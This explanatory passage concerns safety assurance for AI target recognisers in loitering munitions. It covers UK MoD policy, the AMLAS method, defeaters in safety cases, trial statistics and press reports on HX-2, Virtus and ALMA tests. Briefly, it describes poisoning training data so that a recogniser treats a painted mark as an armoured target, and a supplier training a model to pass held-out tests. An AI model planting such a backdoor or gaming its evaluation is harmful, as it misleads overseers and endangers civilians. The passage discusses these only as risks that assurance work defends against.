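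The ministry planned to develop Part 2, the guidance on how to comply, during 2024. An internal version seems to exist, because *The UK's AI Principles*, a web page for project teams, refers them to a "Five Question Primer" in Part 2's Appendix A, but it does not appear to be public. Suppliers can use the AI Practitioner's Handbook from the Defence AI Centre, the part of the ministry that promotes the use of AI. Whittaker's *AI and Defence* describes the handbook's templates for model cards, which record a model's purpose, performance and limitations, and for system cards, which cover the system around it. The handbook's section on law and ethics was still unfinished. A model card is useful evidence for a safety case, but someone still has to argue that the results on it are good enough.

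*Laying the Groundwork*, the Ministry of Defence's October 2025 assessment of its own progress, describes implementation as "formative" and says that turning the policy into guidance for particular uses was still under way. Each defence organisation had nominated a senior officer for responsible AI, but these officers do not test or certify systems. The most significant problem in all their statements was a shortage of suitably qualified people. The assessment is about organisations, so it does not show whether any particular weapon complies.

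Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow were similarly cautious in an outside review in 2026. According to PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*, they identified eight areas of difficulty in the requirements of Part 1, including whether evidence and argument are adequate. They concluded that the policy is a foundation that still needs better methods, guidance and organisational capability. They studied the text of the policy, so their findings are predictions of what projects will struggle with.

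### The York method, stage by stage

JSP 936 sets out what a team has to show, but the team has to find its own method. The best developed method is Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), from the University of York. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives the current version. AMLAS fits JSP 936 quite well, partly because the British Ministry of Defence took the policy's criteria for good data from earlier work by two of the same researchers.

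A team following AMLAS goes through six stages while it develops the component. At each stage it fills in an argument template, which is a diagram with a claim at the top, narrower claims below it and evidence at the bottom. The York researchers illustrate the method with a stop sign detector for a self-driving car.

In the scoping stage, the team works out what the component must do for the whole system to be safe, before anyone chooses a type of network. The team describes the component, its surroundings and its safety requirements. The main claim is then that the component meets these requirements in the defined environment. For the car, the researchers consider how many signs a careful driver would miss in 1,000 miles and how many video frames the detector gets of each sign. Two of their three requirements are that the detector finds a stop sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres and reports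 one that is not there in less than 1% of frames.

The false alarm requirement depends heavily on the rest of the car. At 30 frames a second, a false alarm in 1% of frames would produce a phantom stop sign about every three seconds. The car would be usable only if other software ignored signs that appeared in a single frame, so the safety case has to include that software too.

In the requirements stage, the team translates the safety requirements into performance and robustness requirements that developers can train and test against. It uses expert review or simulation to support the claim that the translation is valid. In the example, the detector must score at least 0.90 on mean average precision, a standard measure that combines missed signs, false alarms and misplaced boxes. It must keep that score in rain, fog and glare, and when signs are damaged or partly hidden. A combined score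 can stay high while one type of error gets worse, so the team also has to show that a detector scoring 0.90 meets all three original requirements. Paterson and colleagues list the choice of precise measures as an open question.

The data stage produces the three data sets, a log of how the team made them and a report on whether the sets meet their specification. It supports the claim that the data are sufficient to develop and verify the model. The data must be relevant to the place of use, complete across its conditions, accurately labelled and balanced between classes. Completeness is especially difficult because the number of combinations grows quickly. The example has six features with three or four levels each, which makes 1,728 combinations before the impossible ones are removed. The researchers imagine that the team has too few images of heavy rain and adds artificial ones. The ministry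 warns that a network may respond to features of artificial images that a person would not notice, so these images need their own validation.

The learning stage produces the trained model, a log of design decisions and the results on the developers' own test data. These support the claim that the team developed the model adequately. Because training involves chance, several candidate models may pass, and the team chooses the one with the best balance between missed objects and false detections. With a munition, this choice affects who may die, because a model that misses fewer armoured vehicles will usually propose more tractors as targets. The log should therefore show who chose the balance and why.

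In the verification stage, people independent of the developers test the model on data not used in its development. The results support the claim that the model meets each requirement on unfamiliar inputs. The testers deliberately overrepresent difficult cases, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. For some networks, they can also prove mathematically that small changes to an image will not change the model's answer. These proofs apply only to variations on particular images, and the techniques cannot yet handle many of the large networks that industry uses.

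The deployment stage produces a log of assumptions about the hardware and surroundings, and results from testing the component in the real system. The claim at this stage is that the component still meets its safety requirements in that system. In the example, the car's computer needs a lighter software library that stores the network's numbers less precisely, so the team repeats the verification on that computer. A munition with a small, cheap processor would need the same check.

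Other teams have used AMLAS for emergency braking and for software that recommends sepsis treatment, and Hawkins and others have published a complete argument for a wildfire alert system. Staff found that a prostate cancer tool already in clinical use could correctly detect cancer but mark too little of the tissue, a hazard the original analysis had missed. These cases are good evidence that people can follow the method, but they do not show that it makes systems safer, because there is no comparison with systems developed without it. For defence, Paterson and colleagues mention only that AMLAS has supported guidance.

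AMLAS also covers only part of the munition's safety case. It focuses on networks that learn from labelled examples before deployment, which suits the recogniser, but the researchers say it needs further work for other kinds of learning. They also insist that a team combine it with a method for the whole system, because a component is safe or unsafe only in relation to what surrounds it.

### Writing down the doubts

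A team that follows AMLAS mostly collects reasons to believe its claims. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) also covers reasons to disbelieve them. Robin Bloomfield and colleagues at Adelard, a London safety consultancy, wrote it for the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the ministry's research organisation. It includes templates for safety requirements, hazard analysis, the learned component itself, and a design in which a safety monitor checks that component. It also includes general templates for recording doubts and for judging how far to trust a piece of evidence.

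Adelard's approach allows a few kinds of step between claims, and each step needs its own justification. For example, an engineer can make a vague claim precise, divide a claim into parts, or replace a claim about one thing with a claim about something similar. A team that tests the recogniser on an office computer and claims the same result for the munition is making a replacement, so it has to explain why the recogniser would behave alike on both. Paterson and colleagues criticise the Adelard templates for giving no guidance on connecting the argument to the network's development. AMLAS supplies that connection, so a team can sensibly use both.

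The doubts are called defeaters. A defeater is a stated reason to doubt a claim ("the recogniser proposes excavators"), the evidence for it ("the labels are wrong") or the link between them ("the images are good, but they all show summer"). The philosopher John Pollock used the term in his work on reasoning that new information can overturn, and engineers at Carnegie Mellon University later applied it to safety arguments. Once the team has stated a defeater, it looks for evidence against it. If it finds enough, it keeps the claim. Otherwise it has to change the claim or the design, or leave the doubt in the safety case where the duty holder will see it.

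### One branch for the example munition

Suppose the munition's safety case claims that "the recogniser does not propose an object outside the approved class". No recogniser can meet this claim every time, so the team has to decide how many wrong proposals it can tolerate. Over quiet farmland, the camera sees about two civilian vehicles per flight. The team pessimistically assumes that operators confirm one in ten wrong proposals. If the recogniser wrongly proposes one in 400 of the civilian vehicles it sees, there will be 2 × 1/400 × 1/10, or 0.5 unsafe attacks per 1,000 launches, which is half the munition's total allowance of one.

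The revised claim is that, within the operating limits, version 3 wrongly proposes at most one in 400 of the vehicles it sees that are not one of the six approved types. The team must count vehicles, not video frames. A camera might film a tractor for ten seconds, or 300 frames. If the recogniser were wrong in one frame in 1,000, and its errors were independent, it would propose about 26% of such tractors in at least one frame. Errors in neighbouring frames tend to occur together, so the real figure would probably be lower, but a recogniser could still score very well frame by frame and be unfit for use.

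Four narrower claims support the revised one. The evidence is invented, like the munition.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| One in 400 is strict enough | Hazard analysis and the calculation above |
| The verification images represent what crews will see | Log of 40 camera flights over farms in three regions, compared with a count of local vehicles |
| Version 3 meets the requirement on those images | 4 wrong proposals among 4,000 vehicles, or one in 1,000 |
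| The munition behaves like the network that the team tested | The same 4 errors on the munition's own camera and processor |

The munition's 60 trial flights add little evidence to this branch of the argument. At two civilian vehicles per flight, the recogniser would have encountered only about 120, and a trial range probably has less farm traffic than ordinary countryside.

A manufacturer may find military images easier to get than civilian ones. In September 2026, the Ministry of Defence offered up to 12 companies access to Ukrainian drone imagery containing more than six million detections (*British companies to access prized Ukraine data to develop AI drone swarms*). The ministry's examples of what the imagery shows are tanks, artillery, air defence systems, infantry and aerial targets. If the database has few tractors or buses, it will be better for teaching a recogniser what a tank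 looks like than for measuring how often it mistakes a tractor for one. Companies can use the database both to train and to evaluate their models, so they would need to set some of the flights aside for verification.

Suppose a sceptical reviewer challenges this branch, first suggesting that the verification images are near copies of the training images. The verification team can show from the log that it flew over different districts six months later. When the team removes every vehicle that closely resembles one in the training set, the error rate barely changes. This defeater fails, but the team needed both the log and the training images to answer it.

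The reviewer then asks about tracked excavators, which farmers hire to dig drains. Only eight of the 4,000 vehicles are excavators. She obtains images of 40 more, and the recogniser proposes six of them (15%) as armoured vehicles. The overall error rate may still be correct, because excavators are rare, but a crew launching near a drainage scheme would face an error rate 60 times the limit. The team cannot rebut this defeater, so it has to change the claim. It can retrain the recogniser, which would require new test evidence, or forbid launches where excavators are working, in which case the claim would hold only for the remaining land.

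Her last objection is that people will react to the munition. Farmers near the front might weld anti-drone cages onto their tractors, which could make the tractors look more like armoured vehicles. None of the verification images shows such a tractor, because nobody had built one yet. The ministry recommends that risk analyses include reasonably predictable behaviour in hostile surroundings. The team can build a few cages or edit them into existing images, but it cannot foresee every design. This defeater also remains, and there is no obvious way to rewrite the claim to avoid it. The team should record the remaining doubt, along with any measures that limit the consequences, such as a safety monitor or a rule that crews stop and report unfamiliar modifications.

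A duty holder who saw only the result of 4 errors in 4,000 would not have known to ask about excavators or cages.

### Uses in defence so far

The closest published military example is King and Nair (2025), *The challenges of assuring an eXtra Large Autonomous Underwater Vehicle*, which describes the assurance case for a very large autonomous submarine in a fast-paced demonstrator programme. King and Nair used SACE, York's companion method for whole autonomous systems, and model-based safety assurance, in which engineers base the safety analysis on the same computer models as the design. They struggled to find evidence that these methods had been used in practice, particularly in defence, and had to plan much of the implementation themselves.

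King and Nair's experience suggests that a military team can apply a method like SACE on a fast schedule, at least when the designers already work with models. It is less informative about a munition's recogniser. The submarine was an engineering demonstrator, and submarines are unlikely to meet many bystanders. King and Nair also assessed their own work, and SACE covers the whole system, while AMLAS covers the learned component.

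*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) proposes that the US Defense Department organise its evidence around explicit assurance claims, with records ranging from the origin of the training data to cyber security tests. Teams would prepare these claims before fielding and maintain them during operations. American practice relies on a database of hazards, and this change would bring it closer to an argued safety case. The European Defence Agency, which supports military cooperation between EU members, published guidance on developing and evaluating military AI systems in its 2025 white paper *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence*. National authorities still decide what to approve.

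Civilian research may also be transferable. *White paper* (2026), on using civilian research in defence, discusses KI Wissen, an automated driving project that combined learned recognition of objects and pedestrians with explicit knowledge. It compares this with a weapon that combines threat classification with rules on engagement, and sensibly notes that an operator cannot check a classification that comes without a justification. The two problems have a similar structure, but a method that works for pedestrians still needs testing against an enemy, who may use disguise in a way that pedestrians usually do not.

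None of these publications includes a complete argument for the learned recogniser in a weapon in service. Armed forces may have written such arguments and kept them secret, but if so, other teams cannot learn from them.

### Arguing towards a fixed conclusion

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has long argued that people who have to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. She wants them to try to show that it is unsafe. Haddon-Cave made a similar complaint about the Nimrod. Templates could make this worse, because a team can fill in every box and produce something that looks complete. Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that reusing an argument inappropriately can be dangerous, but think explicit templates can reduce this danger because they capture the essence of the argument and evidence without the details of one application.

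Defeaters are the main reply to Leveson, but they work only if someone writes good ones. A team that wants approval can list "the image files may be corrupt", answer it and move on. The excavator defeater is more likely to occur to someone who knows farms, or to a reviewer whose career does not depend on the munition entering service. The duty holder can also require the team to set the pass mark before the test, because afterwards it is tempting to find a reason to accept one in 300.

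Different reviewers may still reach different conclusions. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), which reports discussions with stakeholders in a civil project, lists the need for objective criteria for judging such a case as a difficulty. It adds that auditors need a high level of expertise in both safety and data science. The ministry reports a shortage of qualified people, which makes this a serious problem for the British forces. Unless the reviewer has this expertise, a list of defeaters may lengthen the case without improving it much.

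But abandoning the argument would not remove the bias. The duty holder would receive test results and have to guess why the team thought they were sufficient. With a written argument, an outsider can at least see that the claim about farmland is based on 4,000 vehicles and ask what kinds they were.

### What suppliers withhold

The reviewer of the munition could dismiss her first defeater only because she saw the log and the training images. A supplier may withhold such material as trade secrets. It may also not have all of it, since many developers start from a network that another company trained. CETaS (2024), the security research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, lists opaque supply chains and a lack of robust security testing among the risks of buying AI for national security.

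British policy is strict in principle about AI from outside suppliers. Pollard (2025), in *Defence*, told Parliament that such AI must meet the same standards and give the same level of assurance as AI developed within the Ministry of Defence. Under JSP 936, suppliers that use third-party software must argue convincingly that it does not undermine confidence in the result. But contracting teams only have to consider terms on access to data and algorithms. The ministry's 2025 assessment found that suppliers varied in capability and that its organisations needed more consistent contract terms.

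The safety case could be divided into modules to protect suppliers' secrets. Stakeholders in the civil project discussed letting a supplier share only the claims from its own module and withhold the details behind them. The buyer would learn that the supplier had trained the recogniser on images of 20,000 farm vehicles, but would not see the images. The buyer would then have to trust the claims unless an independent auditor could inspect the module under a confidentiality agreement.

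The ministry can also test the recogniser without looking inside it. Images it collects after the supplier has delivered version 3 can't have been in that version's training data, so testing on them answers the suspicion about near copies without the supplier's help. The images can also include excavators, provided someone thinks to include them. The ministry should keep the images to itself, because a supplier that obtained them could train the next version to pass the test.

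Such a test is unlikely to reveal deliberate tampering. Someone who inserted images into the training data could teach the recogniser to treat any vehicle with a certain painted mark as an armoured one, and testers would be unlikely to show it that mark by chance. This is one reason the ministry requires teams to document where all training and test data came from. If a supplier conceals this, no number of ordinary test images can rule out tampering.

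Buyers will have to ask for access to the data log early, because they have the most leverage before signing. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026) reports that the UK Ministry of Defence has sent AI purchases through a three-month fast track since April 2026. Previously, contracts worth more than £20 million took an average of six and a half years to award. If the draft contract doesn't include access to the log, the safety team may never get it.

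## Judging how much the trials show

The example munition's 60 trial flights added little to the argument about its recogniser, because the camera saw so few civilian vehicles. They are better evidence about the munition as a whole, since every flight used the launcher, data link, recogniser, operator and arming software together. The safety target is at most one unsafe attack per 1,000 launches, and the munition made none in 60. To judge that result, the duty holder needs to know how often a munition that fails to meet the safety target would also complete 60 flights without an unsafe attack.

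### What a clean record can rule out

Suppose that every launch has the same chance *p* of ending in an unsafe attack. The chance that *n* independent launches are all safe is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* were one in 10, the chance of 60 safe launches would be only about 0.2%, so the team can dismiss a value that high. If *p* were one in 100, the chance would be the 55% already mentioned, so the team can't dismiss that value.

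Statisticians commonly treat a failure rate *p* as implausible if the chance of *n* clean trials at that rate is below 5%. The highest rate that is still plausible after *n* clean trials therefore satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). This is the one-sided 95% upper limit. It is close to 3/*n* unless *n* is very small, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

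| Clean trials | 95% upper limit on the unsafe rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 17 | 16% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

After 60 clean flights, the upper limit on the rate of unsafe attacks is 4.9%, which is 49 times the target of 0.1%. The munition may be far better than that, since one with a true rate of one in 100,000 would almost certainly also have had 60 clean flights. But if the true rate were at the limit, an army that launched 60,000 munitions would make about 2,900 unsafe attacks, where the target allows 60. The 95% confidence level means that the method sets the limit too low at most one time in 20, not that there is a 95% probability that this munition's rate is below 4.9%.

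To show that the rate of unsafe attacks is no higher than one in 1,000, the team needs 2,995 flights without one. At ten flights a week, that takes nearly six years. If one flight ends in an unsafe attack, the total rises to about 4,740 flights. The team finds this total by solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05 for *n*, with *p* set to 0.001. The left side is the probability that a munition with a failure rate of exactly one in 1,000 would fail no more than once in *n* flights.

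Good munitions can fail this test too. A munition that exactly meets the target has only a 5% chance of completing 2,995 flights without a failure, and one that is ten times better has a 74% chance. A manufacturer therefore has to beat the target by a wide margin to be confident of passing.

Each launch can also use up a munition. Germany planned to buy 4,350 HX-2 loitering munitions, with ground equipment and training, from Helsing for €267.7 million, according to ECCI's *Germany Invests in Killer Drones, but Strikes Miss the Mark in Ukraine* (2026), a repost of a POLITICO article. A trial of 2,995 launches would use more than two-thirds of that order. Testers can save munitions by flying them without warheads and pulling up before impact, but those flights leave out the final dive.

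### Where a short trial departs from the assumptions

The formula assumes the flights are independent. Suppose the team flew ten munitions a day for six summer days, over one range against one parked target. If low sun confuses the recogniser, it may make mistakes on every flight on a bright evening and on none on a cloudy day. In the extreme case, all the flights on one day succeed or fail together, so the team has only six independent trials and the upper limit is 39%. The real limit will be between 4.9% and 39%, and the team can lower it by spreading the flights over more days, places, crews and targets.

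It also assumes that the trial conditions match those of use, which is hard to arrange in Europe. Resilience Media's *At Haraka Storm, failure is a ‘feature, not a bug’ for Stark* explains that companies can rarely test in British or European airspace because of the risk to people nearby. Several took their drones to a British Army exercise in Kenya in October 2025, where they faced torrential rain and 35-degree heat. One source said the organisers partly wanted to inform decisions about NATO's eastern flank. The Kenyan heat is a good test of a battery, but a recogniser that works there may still fail over Baltic farmland in November.

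Testers also clear civilians from a range, so the trial omits the most important situation, in which the recogniser encounters civilian vehicles. Even if the trial had included the 120 civilian vehicles that quiet farmland would have supplied, a recogniser that wrongly proposes one in every 1,000 as a target would have an 89% chance of making no wrong proposals. The operator would then have had none to reject, so the trial would provide no evidence that operators catch the recogniser's mistakes.

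In *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022) show how to include use outside the operating limits in the calculation. Since nobody can test every situation outside the limits, they assume the component fails in all of them. If *q* is the share of launches outside the limits and *p* is the upper bound on the failure rate from testing within the limits, the overall failure rate is at most *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*. They suggest estimating *q* from records of past use and experts.

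Suppose that crews launch the example munition outside its limits once in 2,000 times. The team would then need about 5,990 clean flights to meet the target, instead of 2,995. If crews launched outside the limits once in 1,000 times, no amount of testing would be enough. These figures assume that every such launch causes harm, though many would harm nobody. But they show that a duty holder can sometimes gain more from getting crews to keep to the limits more reliably than from another year of trials.

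The munition must also stay the same throughout the trial, although engineers will want to fix faults as they find them. If they retrain the recogniser after flight 40, only the remaining 20 flights test the version they want to field, and the upper limit is 14%. Updates after fielding cause the same problem.

Competitions add a selection effect. Suppose 20 companies each enter a munition that makes an unsafe attack on an average of one flight in 20. Each has about a 5% chance of completing 60 flights without an unsafe attack, but there is a 61% chance that at least one of them will, and its maker will probably win. A buyer who runs something like the Gauntlet should therefore test the winner again and calculate the limit from the new flights only.

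### Very low failure rates and prior evidence

Some systems would need more trials than anyone could run. Aircraft engineers often aim for fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Under the 3/*n* rule, showing that an aircraft meets this target would take three billion flight hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. NASA researchers Ricky Butler and George Finelli made this argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993).

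Butler and Finelli also argued that engineers can't establish such a low rate by extrapolating from how quickly they find and remove bugs. Nor can engineers multiply the failure rates of separately written programs, because different programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. An army that put two recognisers in one munition would face a similar problem, since if one recogniser misclassifies a tractor as an armoured vehicle, the other may well do the same.

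Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini similarly showed in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) that, without strong prior knowledge, a system that has run for some time without failing has only about an even chance of running that long again. After 60 clean flights, an analyst who began by treating every failure rate as equally likely would put the chance of another 60 at 61 in 121.

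The munition's safety target is much less demanding than an airliner's, so an army could test for it directly if it had enough time and munitions. An army without them can use Bayesian methods, which combine the trial results with earlier evidence. Suppose a duty holder thinks that the rate of unsafe events is either negligible or one in 100 flights, and gives the higher rate a 10% chance. A munition with the higher rate would complete 60 flights without an unsafe event 55% of the time, and one with the negligible rate would practically always do so. After 60 flights with no unsafe events, the chance that the higher rate is correct falls to 0.1 × 0.55 / (0.1 × 0.55 + 0.9), or about 6%. A more sceptical duty holder who started at 50% would end at 35%.

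Both used the same flights and the same arithmetic, so the difference comes entirely from what they believed beforehand. To reach the target of one in 1,000 with only 60 flights, the team would need prior evidence worth more than 2,900 clean flights. It might count launches of an earlier version, but at less than full weight because the system has since been retrained. If it counts 1,500 clean launches of version 2 at half weight, the upper limit falls to about one in 270. The calculation doesn't justify the half weight, so the team has to defend it separately.

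In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) say that prior evidence is especially hard to find for learned components. The researchers, two of whom work at the British defence ministry's research laboratory, point out that small changes to an image can alter a network's answer and that the number of possible images is enormous. They propose measuring how often small changes produce a wrong answer in each region of the possible inputs, then weighting each region by how often the system will encounter it.

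That weighting is called the operational profile, and it can change the result greatly. The munition's recogniser wrongly proposed 15% of tracked excavators. Where excavators are 0.2% of vehicles, they add 0.3 wrong proposals per 1,000 vehicles. Near a drainage scheme where they are 5%, they add 7.5, three times the total allowed by the requirement of one in 400. Dong and colleagues tried their method on simulated underwater vehicles and a real ground vehicle. The method still depends on somebody estimating the profile correctly, and in a war the enemy can change the profile.

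### Recorded imagery and simulation

Recorded imagery is the cheapest way to test a recogniser on more vehicles. In the invented example, the recogniser wrongly proposed 4 of the 4,000 civilian vehicles in the verification set as targets. The 95% upper limit on its error rate is therefore about one in 437, which just meets the requirement of one in 400. With a fifth error, it would have missed the requirement. At two civilian vehicles per flight, the team would have needed 2,000 trial flights to see as many vehicles.

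Instructors can test operators in a simulator by showing them wrong proposals mixed with correct ones. If the operators reject all of 29 wrong proposals, the upper limit on the rate of wrong confirmations is just under one in ten. With two civilian vehicles per flight, the combined estimate is 2 × 1/437 × 1/10, or about 0.46 unsafe attacks per 1,000 launches. Because either limit could be too low, the confidence in this estimate is at least 90% instead of 95%. Operators who know they are being tested may also be more careful than they would be under fire.

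The figure of 0.46 covers only vehicles that the recogniser wrongly proposed and the operator wrongly confirmed. The team needs separate evidence about the other kinds of unsafe attack on its hazard list.

Images from one flight also share light and weather, so they are not fully independent. For *m* vehicles per flight and a correlation *ρ* between errors on the same flight, a common approximation divides the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. The team filmed about 100 vehicles on each of 40 flights. With a correlation of only 0.01, the 4,000 vehicles count as about 2,000 independent ones, and the upper limit rises to roughly one in 320. The recogniser would then fail its requirement with the same number of errors. The team should therefore estimate the correlation before it decides how many flights to film.

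Wrong labels also matter. Kläs and colleagues describe a stop sign detector that may miss at most two signs in 1,000. With 100,000 perfectly labelled images and a very strict confidence level of 99.99%, the detector passes if it misses fewer than 149. If one label in 1,000 may be wrong, and each wrong label may hide a miss, it must miss fewer than 64. The figures are illustrative, but having a second person check a sample of the munition's labels would probably be worthwhile.

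Recordings are also limited because the camera's route is fixed. If the recogniser would have steered the munition left where the camera aircraft flew straight on, the recording has no images from that path. A simulator can generate them. It can also cut the data link at any moment, add snow, or run all 1,024 combinations of conditions overnight. But its images are artificial, and it includes only what its makers thought of.

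The team should check the simulator against live flights that its makers have not used to adjust it. Before each flight, the team records which vehicles the simulated recogniser proposes, at what distance, and where the simulated munition lands. Afterwards, the team reruns the simulation with the actual route and weather and compares the results vehicle by vehicle. Comparing only the hits is too weak a test, because the real and simulated munitions could both hit a large parked tank even if their recognisers behave quite differently. The simulated recogniser should, for example, be slow to dismiss a tractor in low sun if the real one is.

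The 3/*n* rule also applies to this comparison. If the real and simulated recognisers agree on all 120 civilian vehicles in the trial, they could still disagree on 2.5% of vehicles in general. That is ten times the error rate the team wants to demonstrate, so simulated launches can't replace live ones one for one. The team can get many more comparisons by fixing the munition's camera and processor to a light aircraft and flying it over ordinary farmland.

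Simulation is more convincing as a way to find faults. Dong and colleagues distinguish debug testing, which looks for failures, from assessment testing, which estimates how often they will happen. If a team searches thousands of simulated scenes and finds that wet tarpaulins cause trouble, it can focus its live flights on them. But it can't use the failure rate from those deliberately difficult flights to estimate the rate in normal use.

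### Unreliable weapons and dangerous weapons

A weapon is unreliable if it often fails to do its job, and dangerous if it is likely to hurt the wrong people. Press reports of failed trials rarely separate the two, and several incidents at the American company Anduril show why they should. In November 2025, Reuters' *US defense firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* reported that two of the company's Altius drones had crashed in tests that month, one after an 8,000-foot nosedive. Chomsky reports in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* that the nosedive happened over Eglin, an air base in Florida. A drone that crashes has failed at its job, and it could also kill anyone underneath.

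In May of that year, more than a dozen uncrewed boats using Anduril's software stopped automatically because they had not followed their instructions, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*. The failure shows poor reliability, but a safety engineer would probably want a malfunctioning boat to stop in open water, although doing so in a shipping lane would create a hazard.

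Anduril reported that engineers checking its Altius drone found a software problem that made the launch tube recoil unsafely. The company says it paused the demonstration, fixed the fault and flew the drone successfully two days later. A recoiling tube can injure the crew even when the drone hits its target, so a success rate based on hits would not reflect that danger. Two days may be enough to fix a known fault and check the fix, but it is too short to show through repeated launches that the fault has become rare.

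Anduril's general reply was that it runs thousands of tests a year at six sites and that journalists had picked out a few bad ones. "We do fail… a lot," it told the Wall Street Journal, according to Sherwood News. The objection is reasonable, because a company that tests more will have more crashes, and nobody can calculate a failure rate without the number of tests. But Anduril did not publish how many of its tests ended in a fall, a fire or an injury, so readers still cannot calculate that rate.

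Reliability and safety can also conflict. A munition that aborts its attack whenever its recogniser has low confidence will hit fewer targets, but probably also fewer civilian vehicles such as tractors. If a contract rewards only hits, the manufacturer has a reason to lower the confidence required to attack. On a range where the target is the only vehicle, this change will improve the score without revealing any added risk to other vehicles.

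### Conflicting results for HX-2 and Virtus

The HX-2 has one of the fullest public trial records of any recent loitering munition, although most of it comes from leaks. Kohanets and Frolova, in *Bundeswehr Moves on $1.04 Billion AI Drone Order After 90% Hit Rate*, relay reports that the HX-2 hit its target on all 17 launches in a secret German trial at Munster in October 2025. POLITICO saw German defence ministry information that listed 5 successes in 14 deployments in Ukraine. Razomua.media's *Helsing HX-2 struck 15 of 17 targets in Lithuania* is the only source for a report that American and British troops hit 15 of 17 targets with the HX-2 under jamming in Lithuania in spring 2026.

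| Trial | Reported hits | 95% limit on the hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Munster, Germany | 17 of 17 | At least 84% |
| Ukraine | 5 of 14 | At most 61% |
| Pabradė, Lithuania | 15 of 17 | At least 67% |

Helsing replied that it had too few drones at the front to support reliable conclusions, and that hit rates elsewhere were close to 100%. The company is right that 14 deployments can't establish the true rate. But a munition with a 90% hit rate would hit five times or fewer in 14 attempts only about once in 800,000 such sets, so the small sample does not explain the difference. Something else must have differed, such as the conditions, the version of the munition, or what the record keepers counted as an attempt.

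The reports give different causes for the same result. According to POLITICO's information, the causes were mostly technical, including unstable video and limited target acquisition, while Defence24's *Germany bets big on kamikaze drones with a spotty record in Ukraine* blames Russian jamming. According to a further ministry presentation, seen by Bloomberg and described by the Kyiv Post, only 25% of the HX-2s in one regiment's tests could launch, and the drones lacked the guidance and target acquisition software that the contract required. Helsing rejected many of these findings, including the high rate of failed launches, and the ministry said that its management had not approved the presentation.

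If the software really was missing, the Ukrainian results are not evidence for or against the learned component. That is a serious obstacle to using combat experience as prior evidence. POLITICO also found the documents unclear on whether Germany was buying the same variant.

Stark, a Berlin company that makes a competing munition called Virtus, had worse results that autumn. According to one of Resilience Media's mostly anonymous sources, it took four drones to Kenya and launched two, and both missed by a wide margin. A battery also caught fire, in mid-air according to that source and on impact according to the Financial Times. In Militarnyi's *Drone startup Stark clarifies reports on UK and German army trials*, a company spokesperson called the exercises experimental and said that Stark had flown more than a dozen successful missions in Kenya. Both accounts could be true if most of those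 missions did not include a strike.

Two misses are weak evidence about the hit rate, since a munition that hits 70% of the time would miss twice in a row about 9% of the time. For the safety case, where the drones landed matters more than the fact that they missed, but the reports do not include the landing sites. The battery fire needs an investigation even if such fires are rare, because soldiers carry and store these weapons.

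After the German army's Munster results, Carsten Breuer, the head of the German armed forces, said publicly in December 2025 that both munitions hit more than 90% of the time, but he did not give the number of launches. The procurement agency disclosed neither the number of launches nor the success rates for live-warhead tests at Meppen in 2026, according to UA.News' *German attack drones pass live-fire tests*. Those tests covered the final approach and the warhead's effect on impact, and left the interaction of the munition's other parts for later.

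Germany has a useful safeguard. According to Großwald's *Bundeswehr Completes HX-2 Live-Warhead Trials, but Series Orders Wait on Qualification* (2026), parliament allows the armed forces to buy series munitions only after the type has passed qualification, and the firm orders so far cover only munitions for that process. The live-warhead tests were one phase of it, so their success does not release the main order. The safeguard's value still depends on what the recogniser must do to pass qualification, which is not public.

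### Small demonstrations

The most autonomous of the recent tests was a single strike. In January 2026, on a snowy range in Sweden, a drone in BAE Systems Bofors' ALMA loitering munition programme found several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped an explosive on it. A pilot stood by but did not intervene, and people had set the limits of the mission, according to TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*. The strike shows that the system can work, but after one trial without a failure, the upper limit on the probability of failure is still 95%, at 95% confidence.

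BAE's account of the event omits the strike, so the public evidence comes mainly from the press and the software supplier. Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) probably describes the same demonstration, although it does not mention ALMA and lists different target vehicles. The company calls its system "tested and validated". It reports that the drone located targets to within one or two metres and processed images in about 30 milliseconds, and admits that the detector had difficulty in heavy fog. These engineering results are relevant, but Scaleout does not give the number of flights or wrong detections.

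The drone's response to losing sight of its target, in particular, needs testing with other vehicles present. The drone flies to the target's last known position and looks for it again. On a road, the vehicle it finds there may be a different one, which cannot happen on an empty range.

The American company Auterion reported a similarly small successful test in the same month. One operator in Florida directed three drones against three targets and hit them all, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test*. Even if the three flights were independent, which is doubtful for drones that flew together, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate would be 63%.

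The US Army has taken a more gradual approach with LASSO, its programme for a loitering munition that soldiers can carry on their backs. According to DVIDS, the US military's media service, four companies' munitions were at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona in July 2026 for the first of four tests. Testers first checked whether each munition went where it should after losing its data link and whether it stayed inside a boundary set in software. They planned to fly the munitions with live warheads in November, and also to test how well they withstand rough handling and extreme climates.

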